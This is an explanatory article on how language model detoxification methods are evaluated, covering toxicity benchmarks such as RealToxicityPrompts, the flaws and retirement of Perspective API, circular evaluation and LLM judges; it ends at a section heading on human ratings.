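# How to evaluate language model detoxification: toxicity scores, text quality and task performance

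## Detoxification methods and the standard toxicity test

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next in a text, and it writes by drawing one token after another. Models learn these probabilities from very large collections of text, mostly from the web, and some of that text is abusive. Detoxification is any change to a model, its training data or the way it draws tokens that is meant to make its output less toxic. Researchers also use the word for a separate task, rewriting toxic sentences written by people, which has its own data and scores.

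Most automatic toxicity scores use a fairly narrow definition from research into online comments: a text is toxic if it is so rude, insulting or unreasonable that it would probably drive people out of the conversation. *The Scales of Justitia* (Liu, Li et al., 2025) uses a broader definition that covers harmful content in general, including incitement to violence. The narrow definition concerns how a text treats its readers, so calm instructions for a burglary can be non-toxic. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar et al., 2024) compared toxicity scores with the output of a safety classifier and found that toxicity and safety are related but distinct properties. Toxicity can also be explicit (slurs, threats, profanity) or implicit, such as a demeaning stereotype in polite, grammatical prose.

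Models produce such text mainly because their training data contain it. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) scored the web pages used to train GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. They found 4.3% of the pages toxic, even though OpenAI had blocked links from a list of offensive Reddit communities. With no prompt at all, the worst of 100 GPT-2 outputs had an expected toxicity score of 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. The prompt also affects toxicity. CTRL, another early model, was much less toxic than the others when it wrote without a prompt in its Wikipedia-style setting, but nearly as toxic when it was given web sentences to continue. Model size has some effect as well. In Pythia, a family of models trained on the same data, Jain and colleagues found that toxicity rose with the number of parameters and leveled off at around 2.8 billion.

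### Where the methods intervene

Developers can reduce toxicity before training by removing toxic documents from the corpus. Early filters relied on lists of bad words. According to *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026), current filters often add classifiers that score a text's toxicity. Filters still miss some toxic pages. Jain and colleagues found them in mC4, a multilingual web corpus whose makers had already dropped pages containing listed words, though in nine languages they made up less than 0.01% of the sample. Filtering is also expensive to evaluate properly, since a fair comparison requires training two models from scratch, one on each version of the data. A recent variant, *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), rewrites toxic training text into clean text and trains existing models on the result.

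A finished model can also be trained further on clean text. Gehman and colleagues did this to GPT-2 with about 150,000 non-toxic documents from a web corpus. *UniDetox* (Lu, Isonuma and colleagues, 2025) uses synthetic text instead. It trains a copy of GPT-2 on hate speech, then samples text to which the original model gives a much higher probability than the toxic copy does. Training on this text makes a model less like the toxic copy, and the same text works on other models, including the far larger LLaMA-2.

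Preference tuning works from comparisons. The trainer collects pairs of continuations of the same prompt, one wanted and one unwanted, and direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the model to reduce this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_+\mid w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_+\mid w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_-\mid w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_-\mid w)}\right)\right]$$

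Here $w$ is the prompt, $y_+$ the non-toxic continuation and $y_-$ the toxic one. $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the original, $\sigma$ the logistic function and $\beta$ a scaling constant. The loss falls when the model, compared with its frozen copy, shifts probability from toxic continuations to non-toxic ones. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, applied DPO to GPT-2 Medium with 24,576 pairs. They generated both continuations in each pair with GPT-2, using its ordinary continuation of a Wikipedia sentence as $y_+$ and one steered towards toxicity as $y_-$. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs, and the average toxicity score on a set of difficult prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

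Decoding-time methods change how the model picks each token without changing its weights (the numbers it learned in training). *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced PPLM, in which a small classifier takes as input the model's activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes as it processes a text. At each step, PPLM calculates which change to the activations would lower the classifier's toxicity score for the text, and applies it. PPLM is slow, taking 14 seconds per continuation in Gehman and colleagues' tests, compared with 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2.

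Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, use two extra language models in place of the classifier. They train an "expert" on online comments that no annotator had marked as toxic and an "anti-expert" on comments that at least half of the annotators had marked. When the base model is about to choose token $x_t$ after the text $x_{<t}$, the method reweights its probabilities:

$$\tilde P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto P(x_t\mid x_{<t})\left(\frac{P^+(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{P^-(x_t\mid x_{<t})}\right)^{\alpha}$$

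$P$ comes from the base model, $P^+$ from the expert and $P^-$ from the anti-expert, while $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose the expert gives an insult a probability of 0.01 and the anti-expert gives it 0.04. The ratio is 1/4, so with $\alpha = 2$ the insult's original probability is multiplied by 1/16 before rescaling. If both models give a word the same probability, its original probability doesn't change before rescaling. About 650 toxic comments were enough to train a working anti-expert, so the method is easy to adapt to other definitions of toxicity.

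Weight editing changes the model once, by calculation rather than training, and doesn't slow it down. Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, feed a model matched pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences and subtract the activations for one from the activations for the other. They then remove the component of these differences that lies along the average activation for non-toxic sentences, which mostly carries information about common words like "the" and "and". A standard matrix decomposition finds the directions in which the remaining differences are largest. In GPT-2 the top two directions correspond to swearwords and insults and the next two to topics such as politics, so removing even one more direction would erase some of what the model knows about such topics. The edit is $W_{\mathrm{edited}} = (I - P_{\mathrm{toxic}})\,W$, where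 $W$ is a weight matrix and $P_{\mathrm{toxic}}$ projects onto the chosen directions.

Activation steering makes a similar correction while the model is generating. The basic method adds a fixed vector to the activations $h$ at every token, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the average activation on non-toxic examples minus the average on toxic ones. This also shifts harmless text, so later methods apply the correction only when it seems necessary. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) corrects a single coordinate of $h$ only if it reliably separates toxic from non-toxic examples and its current value looks more like the toxic ones. On Gemma-3 4B, a small open model from Google, this cut the share of toxic continuations from 6.52% to 0.48%. A method that chooses when to steer but then shifts every coordinate reached 3.52% under the same limit on lost capability.

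These families overlap. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), editing activations without any training reduced toxicity more than DPO did in the same models. Dan and colleagues also cover guardrails, which are separate classifiers that block toxic prompts or answers. A guardrail can protect users, but it doesn't change the underlying model.

### The RealToxicityPrompts protocol

Researchers evaluate most of these methods with RealToxicityPrompts or a test derived from it. Gehman and colleagues published it in 2020 to measure how often a model produces toxic text when it continues ordinary web writing. They took sentences from OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training corpus, and scored each one for toxicity. Because toxic sentences are rare, they sampled 25,000 sentences from each of four equal score ranges between 0 and 1. They then split each sentence in half, scored the halves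 separately, and used the first half as a prompt. A prompt counts as toxic if its score is above 0.5. The final set has 21,744 toxic prompts and 77,272 non-toxic ones, with an average length of about 12 tokens.

More than a third of the non-toxic prompts must be the beginnings of sentences that later became toxic, because about half of the original sentences were toxic as a whole but only 21,744 of the prompts are. Gehman and colleagues note that the toxicity usually appears in one half of a sentence. The non-toxic prompts are therefore useful for eliciting toxic text, but results on them are a poor estimate of how often a model produces such text in daily use.

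A smaller, even harder challenge subset contains the prompts for which each of the five unmodified model set-ups in the 2020 study (GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and two settings of CTRL) produced at least one continuation that scored 0.9 or higher. Gehman and colleagues counted 1,225 such prompts, but later papers mostly use 1,199. Some of the prompts are toxic themselves, while others are harmless fragments that end in an opening quotation mark or in words like "full of". GPT-2 is bound to do badly on this subset because its own toxic continuations helped to select the prompts.

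For each prompt, the model generates 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens. It draws each token by nucleus sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens that together make up 90% of the distribution. A toxicity classifier then scores each continuation. The original study used Perspective API, a Google service whose score estimates the probability that a text is toxic. The service has known biases, and Google has announced its closure.

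Two numbers summarise the scores. Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the set of prompts, and let $t_{p,i}$ be the score of the $i$-th continuation of prompt $p$. Expected maximum toxicity averages the worst continuation of each prompt:

$$\mathrm{EMT} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{p\in\mathcal{P}} \max_{1\le i\le 25} t_{p,i}$$

Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation among the 25:

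$$\mathrm{TP} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{p\in\mathcal{P}} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\max_{1\le i\le 25} t_{p,i} \ge 0.5\right]$$

Both metrics depend only on the worst continuation, so they respond unevenly to improvement. Suppose that each of the 25 continuations is toxic with the same independent probability $p$. Then the toxicity probability is $1-(1-p)^{25}$. Halving $p$ from 0.2 to 0.1 prevents half of all toxic outputs but lowers the toxicity probability only from 0.996 to 0.928. Cutting $p$ from 0.02 to 0.005 prevents far fewer toxic outputs in absolute terms but lowers the toxicity probability from 0.40 to 0.12. Methods that start from a model with little toxicity can therefore look much more impressive than methods that prevent more toxic outputs in a more toxic model.

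The number of continuations matters just as much. If each continuation has a probability $p = 0.05$ of being toxic, a test with 25 continuations gives a toxicity probability of 0.72, and a test with 10 gives 0.40. Real prompts differ in $p$, which narrows the gap, but results from 10 continuations are still not directly comparable with results from 25.

### From GPT-2 in 2020 to the replication of 2026

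The first results are history now, though they still set the pattern. All of the models in the 2020 study produced toxic text from non-toxic prompts, and GPT-3, about 1,500 times the size of the GPT-2 version in the study, scored almost the same as GPT-2. Gehman and colleagues then tried several remedies on GPT-2 Small:

| Remedy | EMT, toxic prompts | EMT, non-toxic prompts | TP, toxic prompts | TP, non-toxic prompts |
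|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Ban on a list of bad words | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| PPLM | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.17 |

The word ban did little, so much of what the classifier penalises must be something other than listed swearwords. PPLM appears to do best, but it is so slow that it was tested with only 10 continuations per prompt, on a tenth of the prompts. Generating more continuations can only raise the toxicity probability, but the increase is limited. If 83% of prompts produce no toxic text in 10 continuations, at least $0.83^{2.5}$, or 63%, will produce none in the 25 used for the other methods. PPLM's comparable figure for non-toxic prompts is therefore between 0.17 and 0.37. Further training, at 0.23, may well have reduced toxicity more.

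A year later Liu and colleagues ran PPLM on GPT-2 Large with 1,000 non-toxic prompts and found almost no effect, with a toxicity probability of 0.518 against 0.520 for the unmodified model. The extra draws cannot explain a gap that large. The bigger base model and newly trained classifier may partly explain it, but a method's result on one model is weak evidence of how it will perform on another. In the same study, DExperts lowered expected maximum toxicity from 0.527 to 0.314 and toxicity probability from 0.520 to 0.128 on 10,000 non-toxic prompts. Further training on clean text lowered them to 0.428 and 0.360. DExperts also lowered toxicity probability from 0.515 to 0.111 on a version of GPT-3 that the researchers could access only through OpenAI's API.

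Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, set out to replicate DExperts, using GPT-2 Small as the base model and its inventors' released expert and anti-expert. GPT-2 Small alone gave toxic continuations 4.2% of the time. With DExperts it gave none, which Surana and colleagues report as a safety rate of 100%. Each continuation took 2 seconds with DExperts, up from 0.2. Running three models instead of one accounts for a factor of about three, and the rest of the slowdown presumably comes from the implementation.

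The replication supports the claim that DExperts lowers toxicity, but it is a weaker test than the original. Surana and colleagues drew one continuation per prompt, while the 2020 figure of 48% counts prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25 draws. That accounts for most of the gap between their 4.2% and the 48%, which describe the same model on the same kind of prompt. If every non-toxic prompt carried a 4.2% risk, 25 draws would give 66%, but the risk is concentrated in some prompts, so the real figure is lower. The zero for DExperts is harder to reconcile with the earlier work. A toxicity probability of 0.128 over 25 draws implies that, on average, at least one continuation in about 180 was toxic, and Liu and colleagues got that result with stronger steering ($\alpha = 2.0$ against 1.5). A single draw on a limited set of prompts can easily miss events that rare. With 1,000 prompts,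 for instance, a true rate of 0.3% would produce no toxic continuations about one time in twenty.

Surana and colleagues lowered $\alpha$ because the text had become repetitive, and they also added a penalty on repeated words to the DExperts runs but not to the plain GPT-2 runs. The penalty could explain some of the difference between the two conditions. They describe the quality of the output as acceptable but give no fluency score. They should have measured it, since the text had needed two corrections for repetition.

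By 2026, papers were using different versions of the protocol. Lu and colleagues keep the 25 continuations of 20 tokens and both metrics, but use other prompts and Detoxify, a free classifier. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) also uses Detoxify, and reports the average score on the challenge subset. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) reports the maximum, the mean and the toxic share on 1,199 challenge prompts. Fereidouni and colleagues draw 10 continuations and report the percentage that a third classifier labels toxic. Each choice is defensible, but two papers can now both report "toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts" without having any comparable numbers. The only safe comparison is between a method and its baseline within one paper.

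### What other prompt sets add

RealToxicityPrompts consists of short English fragments, and its scores tend to reflect open rudeness. *ToxiGen* covers implicit hate. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 to generate its 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups. Half are toxic and half benign, and 98.2% contain no slur or profanity. For part of the set, they steered GPT-3 towards hateful statements that a toxicity classifier would pass and harmless ones that it would flag. They built the dataset to train better classifiers, but detoxification researchers have since used the statements as prompts. Scoring the results is difficult because a classifier that misses implicit hate in the prompts will also miss it in the continuations.

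Surana and colleagues ran DExperts on ToxiGen and found 98.5% of continuations safe, down from 100%. They interpret the drop as a lack of robustness against implicit hate. That could be right, since the anti-expert learned from mostly explicit comments. But they did not run plain GPT-2 on the same prompts, so the 1.5% of unsafe continuations could reflect a large reduction or none. They also allowed 30 tokens per continuation instead of 20, which makes toxic text more likely to appear, and scored the results with Perspective API, one of the classifiers that misclassify ToxiGen sentences.

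PolygloToxicityPrompts covers 17 languages, with 25,000 prompts in each. Jain and colleagues made the prompts by cutting whole documents in half, whereas RealToxicityPrompts cut sentences, so each prompt is about 400 tokens long and gives the model much more context. Among the multilingual models they tested, toxicity was high in Hindi and Czech and lowest in Russian and Dutch. Across all 62 models tested, the average toxicity score ranged from 0.078 for a chat version of Llama 2 to 0.328 for a Pythia model with no safety training. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) uses about 1,500 of the English prompts as a second test alongside the challenge subset, because the longer context draws out more toxicity. A separate set, RTP-LX, covers 28 languages with prompts adapted by hand from RealToxicityPrompts.

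Chat models need different test prompts because they answer requests, and few users give them half a sentence to finish. Dan and colleagues list several kinds of prompt that challenge these models: instructions to play a persona, requests that mix two languages, and conversations that build up over many turns. One set, TET, contains 2,546 prompts filtered from a million real conversations with language models. A method that appears to remove nearly all toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts may still leave a good deal of it in responses to these prompts.

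The results from PolygloToxicityPrompts also show that a low toxicity score can be misleading. The least toxic of the multilingual models was bloomz-560m, a very small one. Its continuations averaged 96 characters, compared with 524 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, and Jain and colleagues suspect that it scored well because it wrote short, poor text. A model that output nothing would score even better. Evaluations therefore need to check text quality and task performance as well as toxicity, because toxicity scores measure neither.

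## Studies of the tools that assign toxicity scores

Toxicity scores can also mismeasure toxicity, because the trained classifiers that produce them make errors. Much of this research uses Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017 to help websites moderate comments. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) counts 241 papers that use or study it. Of these, 61 use it to grade language models, 50 to measure online discussion and 29 to filter training data. Another 83 test it or try to outperform it, and 18 are critiques.

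### What a Perspective score measures

Perspective was trained on comments rated by crowd workers. At least ten workers rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", without seeing the conversation around it. Most toxicity scores rest on the narrow public definition in Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, which requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away. The workers' instructions required only one of the two, so "you idiot" between old friends could count as toxic for the workers without meeting the public definition. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the model was therefore trained on labels that don't match what its users think it measures. They also doubt that toxic comments drive people away. In one experiment they cite, people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their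 feeds, which suggests that toxic text keeps some readers around.

Perspective scores each text alone, with no information about who is speaking, to whom, or in reply to what. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) asked a fine-tuned Llama model to write something mean about Asian students and sampled more than one answer. In one answer the model rebuked the user for being xenophobic, and in another it called the students enemies and a danger to the nation. The rebuke scored 0.548 and the hateful answer 0.654, so the usual threshold of 0.5 marks both as toxic. A model that refuses hateful requests sharply may therefore look worse on this measure than one that changes the subject.

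Perspective also scores only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation doesn't mention. A 20-token continuation fits easily within the limit, but an insult beyond it, such as in the third paragraph of a long chat answer, has no effect on the score.

The probability that a text with a given score is toxic depends on how common toxic texts are in the corpus, so the score cannot be read directly as a probability, though it looks like one. Jigsaw normalised the score on a dataset that was half toxic and half harmless. Suppose that in such a dataset, toxic texts with a score of 0.8 outnumber harmless ones by 4 to 1. In a corpus where only 5% of texts are toxic, but the toxic and harmless texts otherwise resemble Jigsaw's, the starting odds are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1. The odds that a text with a score of 0.8 is toxic are then 4 to 19, a probability of about 17%. Toxic texts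 are also rare in the output of a detoxified model, so many of the continuations that still get high scores may be false alarms, and human raters do often disagree with such scores.

Perspective's score reflects how likely readers are to see a text as toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. A mild insult that every reader recognises can score higher than a veiled threat that half of them miss. DPO more than halved GPT-2's average score in Lee and colleagues' experiment, but that doesn't mean the text became half as toxic. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025), a study of posts about immigration on X, uses language models instead of Perspective for this reason.

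Researchers need a threshold to turn scores into labels. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) puts the usual range at 0.5 to 0.7, and Hartmann and colleagues found that many papers don't report the threshold they used. The choice of threshold can affect results more than the detoxification method being tested. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) rescored, in 2023, the full sentences from which the RealToxicityPrompts prompts were taken. About 25% of them scored above 0.5, but only 5% scored above 0.75.

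*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial moderation services using five million queries. Perspective's overall performance score was 0.62, compared with 0.83 for OpenAI's service. All five services missed implicit hate and relied heavily on identity words such as "black". The audit was about hate speech, which is narrower than toxicity, so the difference in definition may explain part of Perspective's low score. Benchmarks that do label toxicity usually use the same annotation scheme as Perspective's training data, so a good result on them mainly shows that Perspective learned the scheme.

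Errors also differ between languages. Nogara and colleagues found that German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines had a median score of 0.132, while English machine translations of the same tweets had a median of 0.012. Scores for Italian tweets barely changed after translation, so the German gap probably isn't due to translation softening the text. In tweets from German-speaking countries, a handful of exact values made up more than 10% of all scores, which looks like a fault in the scoring model rather than a sign of more toxic tweets. Comparisons of a language model's toxicity across languages, such as the one by Jain and colleagues, may partly reflect such errors.

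### How rescoring changed published results

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time. Users could not choose a version, and Jigsaw said it could not announce every update. Pozzobon and colleagues measured the effect by sending old texts to the service again.

In RealToxicityPrompts, the number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 in 2020 to 11,676 in 2023. Pozzobon and colleagues describe this as a 49% reduction, although their counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went the other way. Many of the changes were clearly corrections. The 2020 version gave 0.87 to a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, and 0.78 to a question about developing an IoT ("internet of things") product. By 2023 these scores were 0.01 and 0.02. Some obscene compound words that the 2020 version had missed scored high in 2023, including one that rose from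 0.11 to 0.89.

The newer version was better, but its scores were not comparable with the old ones. Researchers often keep the published labels for the prompts and score only their own continuations. For the five model set-ups from 2020, this gave lower toxicity scores than rescoring both prompts and continuations, especially on toxic prompts. This is probably because the old "toxic" group still contained the prompts about the football club and the IoT product, which rarely lead to toxic continuations.

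The changes also affected HELM, a Stanford benchmark that compares many language models and keeps adding new ones. Its maintainers scored each model's continuations only once, when they added the model. After about six months of this, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all 37 models. The share of toxic continuations changed for 13 of them, and 24 changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd because its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. This small drop moved it twelve places because many models in the middle of the table had similar shares. After rescoring, only 1.8 percentage points separated 17th place from 34th. The least toxic models stayed near the top, so rescoring casts doubt on small differences between models much more than on large ones.

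Comparisons of detoxification methods often depend on small differences in toxicity scores. The 2022 paper that introduced UDDIA, a decoding-time method, compared it with baseline figures copied from Liu and colleagues' 2021 paper. This gave UDDIA an advantage, because its text had been scored by a more lenient version of Perspective than the baselines' text had. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text, UDDIA's expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.332 to 0.236. The baselines' scores changed too, and UDDIA looked worse relative to them than it had in the original paper, while further training on clean text looked better.

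Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their continuations, record the date of scoring, and rescore every baseline before comparing it with a new method.

### What the closure ends, and what the archive preserves

That advice will soon be impossible to follow. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day of service and offers no direct help with migration. From 2027, researchers will still be able to run new methods on the same prompts, but they won't be able to score the results with Perspective or rescore the baselines, even where the original continuations are public. Each published score will have come from an unknown version of a model that nobody outside Google can run.

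Researchers were still using Perspective near the end of its service. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) chose it for its range of categories, its standing in research and its consistency on large datasets. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026), which proposes a new detoxification method, also relies on it.

Between May and August 2026, Hartmann and colleagues ran 77 public datasets through Perspective to preserve some of its scores. They released scores for 5.9 million texts, including texts from RealToxicityPrompts and PolygloToxicityPrompts. Each record has an identifier, six scores (toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity and threat) and the time of the query. Researchers can run a new classifier on the same texts, find where it disagrees with Perspective, and estimate which score on the new classifier corresponds to 0.5 on Perspective.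 They can also use the archive to study Perspective's biases after the service is gone.

The archive has no scores for texts outside it, including continuations from future models. Its scores come only from the 2026 version, so they can't show whether a method from 2021 beat one from 2023. A conversion table from old scores to new ones would be risky, because most of the archived texts are human writing and the relation between two classifiers may be different for a model that has learned to avoid slurs. The archive also leaves out the texts themselves, and some of the social media posts may no longer be available from the original sources. Hartmann and colleagues recommend it only as a fixed reference for historical comparison. They have asked Jigsaw to release the model versions and annotation guidelines. The model versions would be far more useful, because anyone could use them to rescore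 old results.

### Circular evaluation

An evaluation is circular when researchers score a detoxification method with the same classifier they used to build it, for example to select the training data or steer the output. The method then learns to avoid whatever the classifier flags, including text it flags by mistake, and the score cannot reveal those mistakes.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 continuations, of which 100 are toxic: 60 contain swearwords and 40 are politely worded insults. A toxicity classifier catches the 60, misses the 40, and wrongly flags 30 harmless sentences that mention gay people. Method A suppresses everything the classifier flags. Method B learned from human labels, independently of the classifier.

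| Continuations | Before | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, with swearwords | 60 | 0 | 15 |
| Toxic, politely worded | 40 | 40 | 5 |
| Harmless but flagged | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| **Total flagged by the classifier** | 90 | 0 | 45 |
| **Total actually toxic** | 100 | 40 | 20 |

Method A removed 60% of the toxicity and method B removed 80%, but the classifier measured 100% for method A and 50% for method B. Method A also stopped the model from mentioning gay people.

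Some detoxification methods are graded by the same tool that was used in training, though the degree of overlap varies. Gehman and colleagues used Perspective scores to choose the clean documents for GPT-2's further training, then used Perspective to grade the result. Hartmann and colleagues also list DExperts, but the overlap there is weaker. DExperts' two extra models learned from human labels from Jigsaw's annotation work, so the method and the grader share an annotation scheme but not a set of scores. The overlap can also start much earlier, as when Google and DeepMind used Perspective to filter training data. If Perspective wrongly flags a kind of harmless text, a model trained on the filtered data will produce less of that text and get a better toxicity score for it.

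A circular result still has some value. In the example, two thirds of the flagged text really was toxic, and method A removed it. But the measured size of the improvement is unreliable, and so is any ranking of the method against others. Grading with a classifier that had no part in the method would help, but independent classifiers are hard to find because so many were trained on Jigsaw's data.

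### Detoxify, guard models and LLM judges

Detoxify is the most widely used open alternative to Perspective. Detoxify was trained on data from three public competitions that Jigsaw ran, so it shares Perspective's definition of toxicity, and its score likewise estimates how likely a text is to be toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. It covers seven languages, while Perspective covers eighteen. Its developers warn that it tends to rate profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. But anyone can download Detoxify and keep a fixed copy, which prevents the model from being retrained without the user's knowledge. OpenAI's moderation service doesn't offer this protection, because users call it by a name that always points to the latest model, which OpenAI can replace at any time.

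Guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. The user supplies the policy in the prompt, so the definition of unsafe text is explicit, but two papers that use the same guard model with different policies measure different things. Guard models also measure safety, which only partly overlaps with toxicity.

LLM judges are even more flexible, and on average they compare well with the older classifiers. *Optimus* (2025) reports an average F1 score (which accounts for both false alarms and misses, with 100% being perfect) of 90.3% for a classifier built on LLaMA-2-Chat, compared with 70% for Perspective and 74.5% for OpenAI's moderation service. In *How Growing Toxicity Manifests*, human ratings had a correlation of 0.77 with ratings by a small OpenAI model and 0.72 with those by a small Gemma model. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*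 (2025), which covers the separate task of rewriting toxic sentences, compared a dedicated toxicity classifier with LLM judges in nine languages. In every language except Chinese, at least one judge agreed with human raters as well as the classifier did, or better.

Toxicity labels depend heavily on which model assigns them. In tests reported in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, Llama-2-7B-chat labeled harmless text as toxic 46% of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did so only 1% of the time.

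Judges also react to features unrelated to safety. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) gave 11 judges pairs of answers that were identical except that one opened with an apology and a refusal before complying, so the correct verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo almost always chose the apologetic version as safer, while Cohere's Command R strongly favored the version without the apology. The effect was smaller when the answers came from two different models. Adding apologies to one model's answers then changed its win rate by up to 15 percentage points, while swapping the order of the answers changed it by up to 29 points.

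Safety fine-tuning often teaches a model to apologise, and a judge may give a detoxified model a better score for apologising even if the rest of its answer is as bad as before. Checking the judge against human labels doesn't rule this out, since the judges that agreed best with people were not always the hardest to fool. Panels of judges did better but remained sensitive to the same features. Judges can also misread incoherent text.

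The models in that study date from 2023 and 2024, but newer ones have similar problems. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six LLM judges to rate the same answers in English and in translation into five other languages. On answers to requests for advice in fields such as finance, a judge called Command-A gave matching safety verdicts 98.7% of the time, but its Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement (1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance), was 0.09. If a judge calls 99% of answers safe, two random sets of its verdicts will agree about 98% of the time. Similarly, because the output of detoxified models is mostly harmless, two classifiers can agree on 98% of it and still disagree about which continuations are toxic. The judges were more consistent on requests involving violence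 and other overt harm, where four of the six had an alpha of at least 0.75 for safety.

### Scoring several kinds of toxicity at once

All of these tools can reduce toxicity to a single number or label, which causes some of their problems. In *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Model*, Kou, Chen and colleagues (2025) had ten annotators mark each of 15,063 texts with every category that applied, out of 15. Majority voting produced 24,034 labels, about 1.6 per text. For example, a request for help in harming a neighbour without getting caught involves violence, physical harm and deception. If a benchmark accepts only one of these labels, a detector that correctly names another is scored as wrong. The choice of labels also affects how detectors compare. The detector SLDRO did well with single labels but worse than Kou and colleagues' own detector when all the labels counted.

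Separate category scores could show that a detoxification method removed profanity but not threats, which an overall score can hide. Perspective already returned six scores, but most papers kept only the one for toxicity. The new benchmarks aren't a ready replacement because their categories come from OpenAI's usage policy and cover much more than toxicity, including illegal activity. Full annotation is also expensive, and Kou and colleagues could afford only one label per text for their training data.

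### Variation between runs

Even with a perfect classifier, results would vary from one experiment to the next. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models on harmless instruction data, five times each with different random seeds (numbers that control the random choices in training). They then gave each version 440 unsafe requests and recorded the share it fulfilled. The largest gap was between two versions of Llama-3.2-1B that differed only in their seed and fulfilled 73% and 82% of the requests. If the version with the higher share had been the baseline and the other a new safety method, the method would have appeared to cut harmful answers by nine percentage points.

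Scores also varied when Fraser and colleagues tested a single model five times, and more so after fine-tuning than before. The judge can add noise too. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that three of their judges changed between 3.1% and 5.7% from one run to the next, even at settings that should have made them deterministic.

The RealToxicityPrompts protocol averages out most of the randomness in sampling by generating 25 continuations for each of thousands of prompts. These continuations all come from one trained model, so they don't measure how much the results depend on the training seed. For methods that involve training, a small improvement from a single training run is therefore weak evidence that the method works.

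### Is a shared imperfect score better than none?

A common toxicity score can be useful even if it is flawed. Perspective was free and fast, and it let small research groups run tests that they could not have paid people to do. Kou and colleagues put the cost of annotating one online comment at about 1.5 cents. A standard test with 10,000 prompts has 250,000 continuations, which would cost about $3,750 to annotate for every model and setting. If the classifier makes the same errors on a method and on its baseline, the comparison between them can still be right. Without a common score, papers choose different classifiers and their results can't be compared, as is already happening with RealToxicityPrompts. Hartmann and colleagues qualify their own critique by noting that Perspective's faults are so well known partly because Jigsaw published more about it than its competitors did about their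 tools.

Classifier errors can affect a detoxification method and its baseline differently, which weakens comparisons between their scores. Detoxification changes the kind of text a model writes, for example by replacing slurs with politer hostility, which classifiers are worst at recognising. The more effectively a method avoids text the classifier can detect, the less informative its score is about the toxicity that remains. Scores from different times were also only partly comparable, because the scoring changed without notice.

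A fixed open classifier would keep most of the benefits, and its scores would not change over time. Hartmann and colleagues recommend open models with clear version numbers, alongside human labels where possible. This is technically feasible. The widely used lm-evaluation-harness, a collection of language model tests, already gives each test a version number that changes whenever an update would affect results. However, a frozen classifier would have the same blind spots every year, and developers would have longer to learn them. Researchers would still need people to read a sample of the continuations, especially those the classifier rated as non-toxic.

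## Human ratings, and effects on dialects and minority groups

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) is the fullest study in which people rated the output of detoxified models. The researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters at DeepMind and applied three interventions to it, alone and in combination. The model is tiny by today's standards and could only continue text, so its absolute numbers are out of date. The design is still worth copying because the researchers tested the same models with a toxicity classifier, human raters and measures of what the models had lost through detoxification.

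### How people rated the detoxified models

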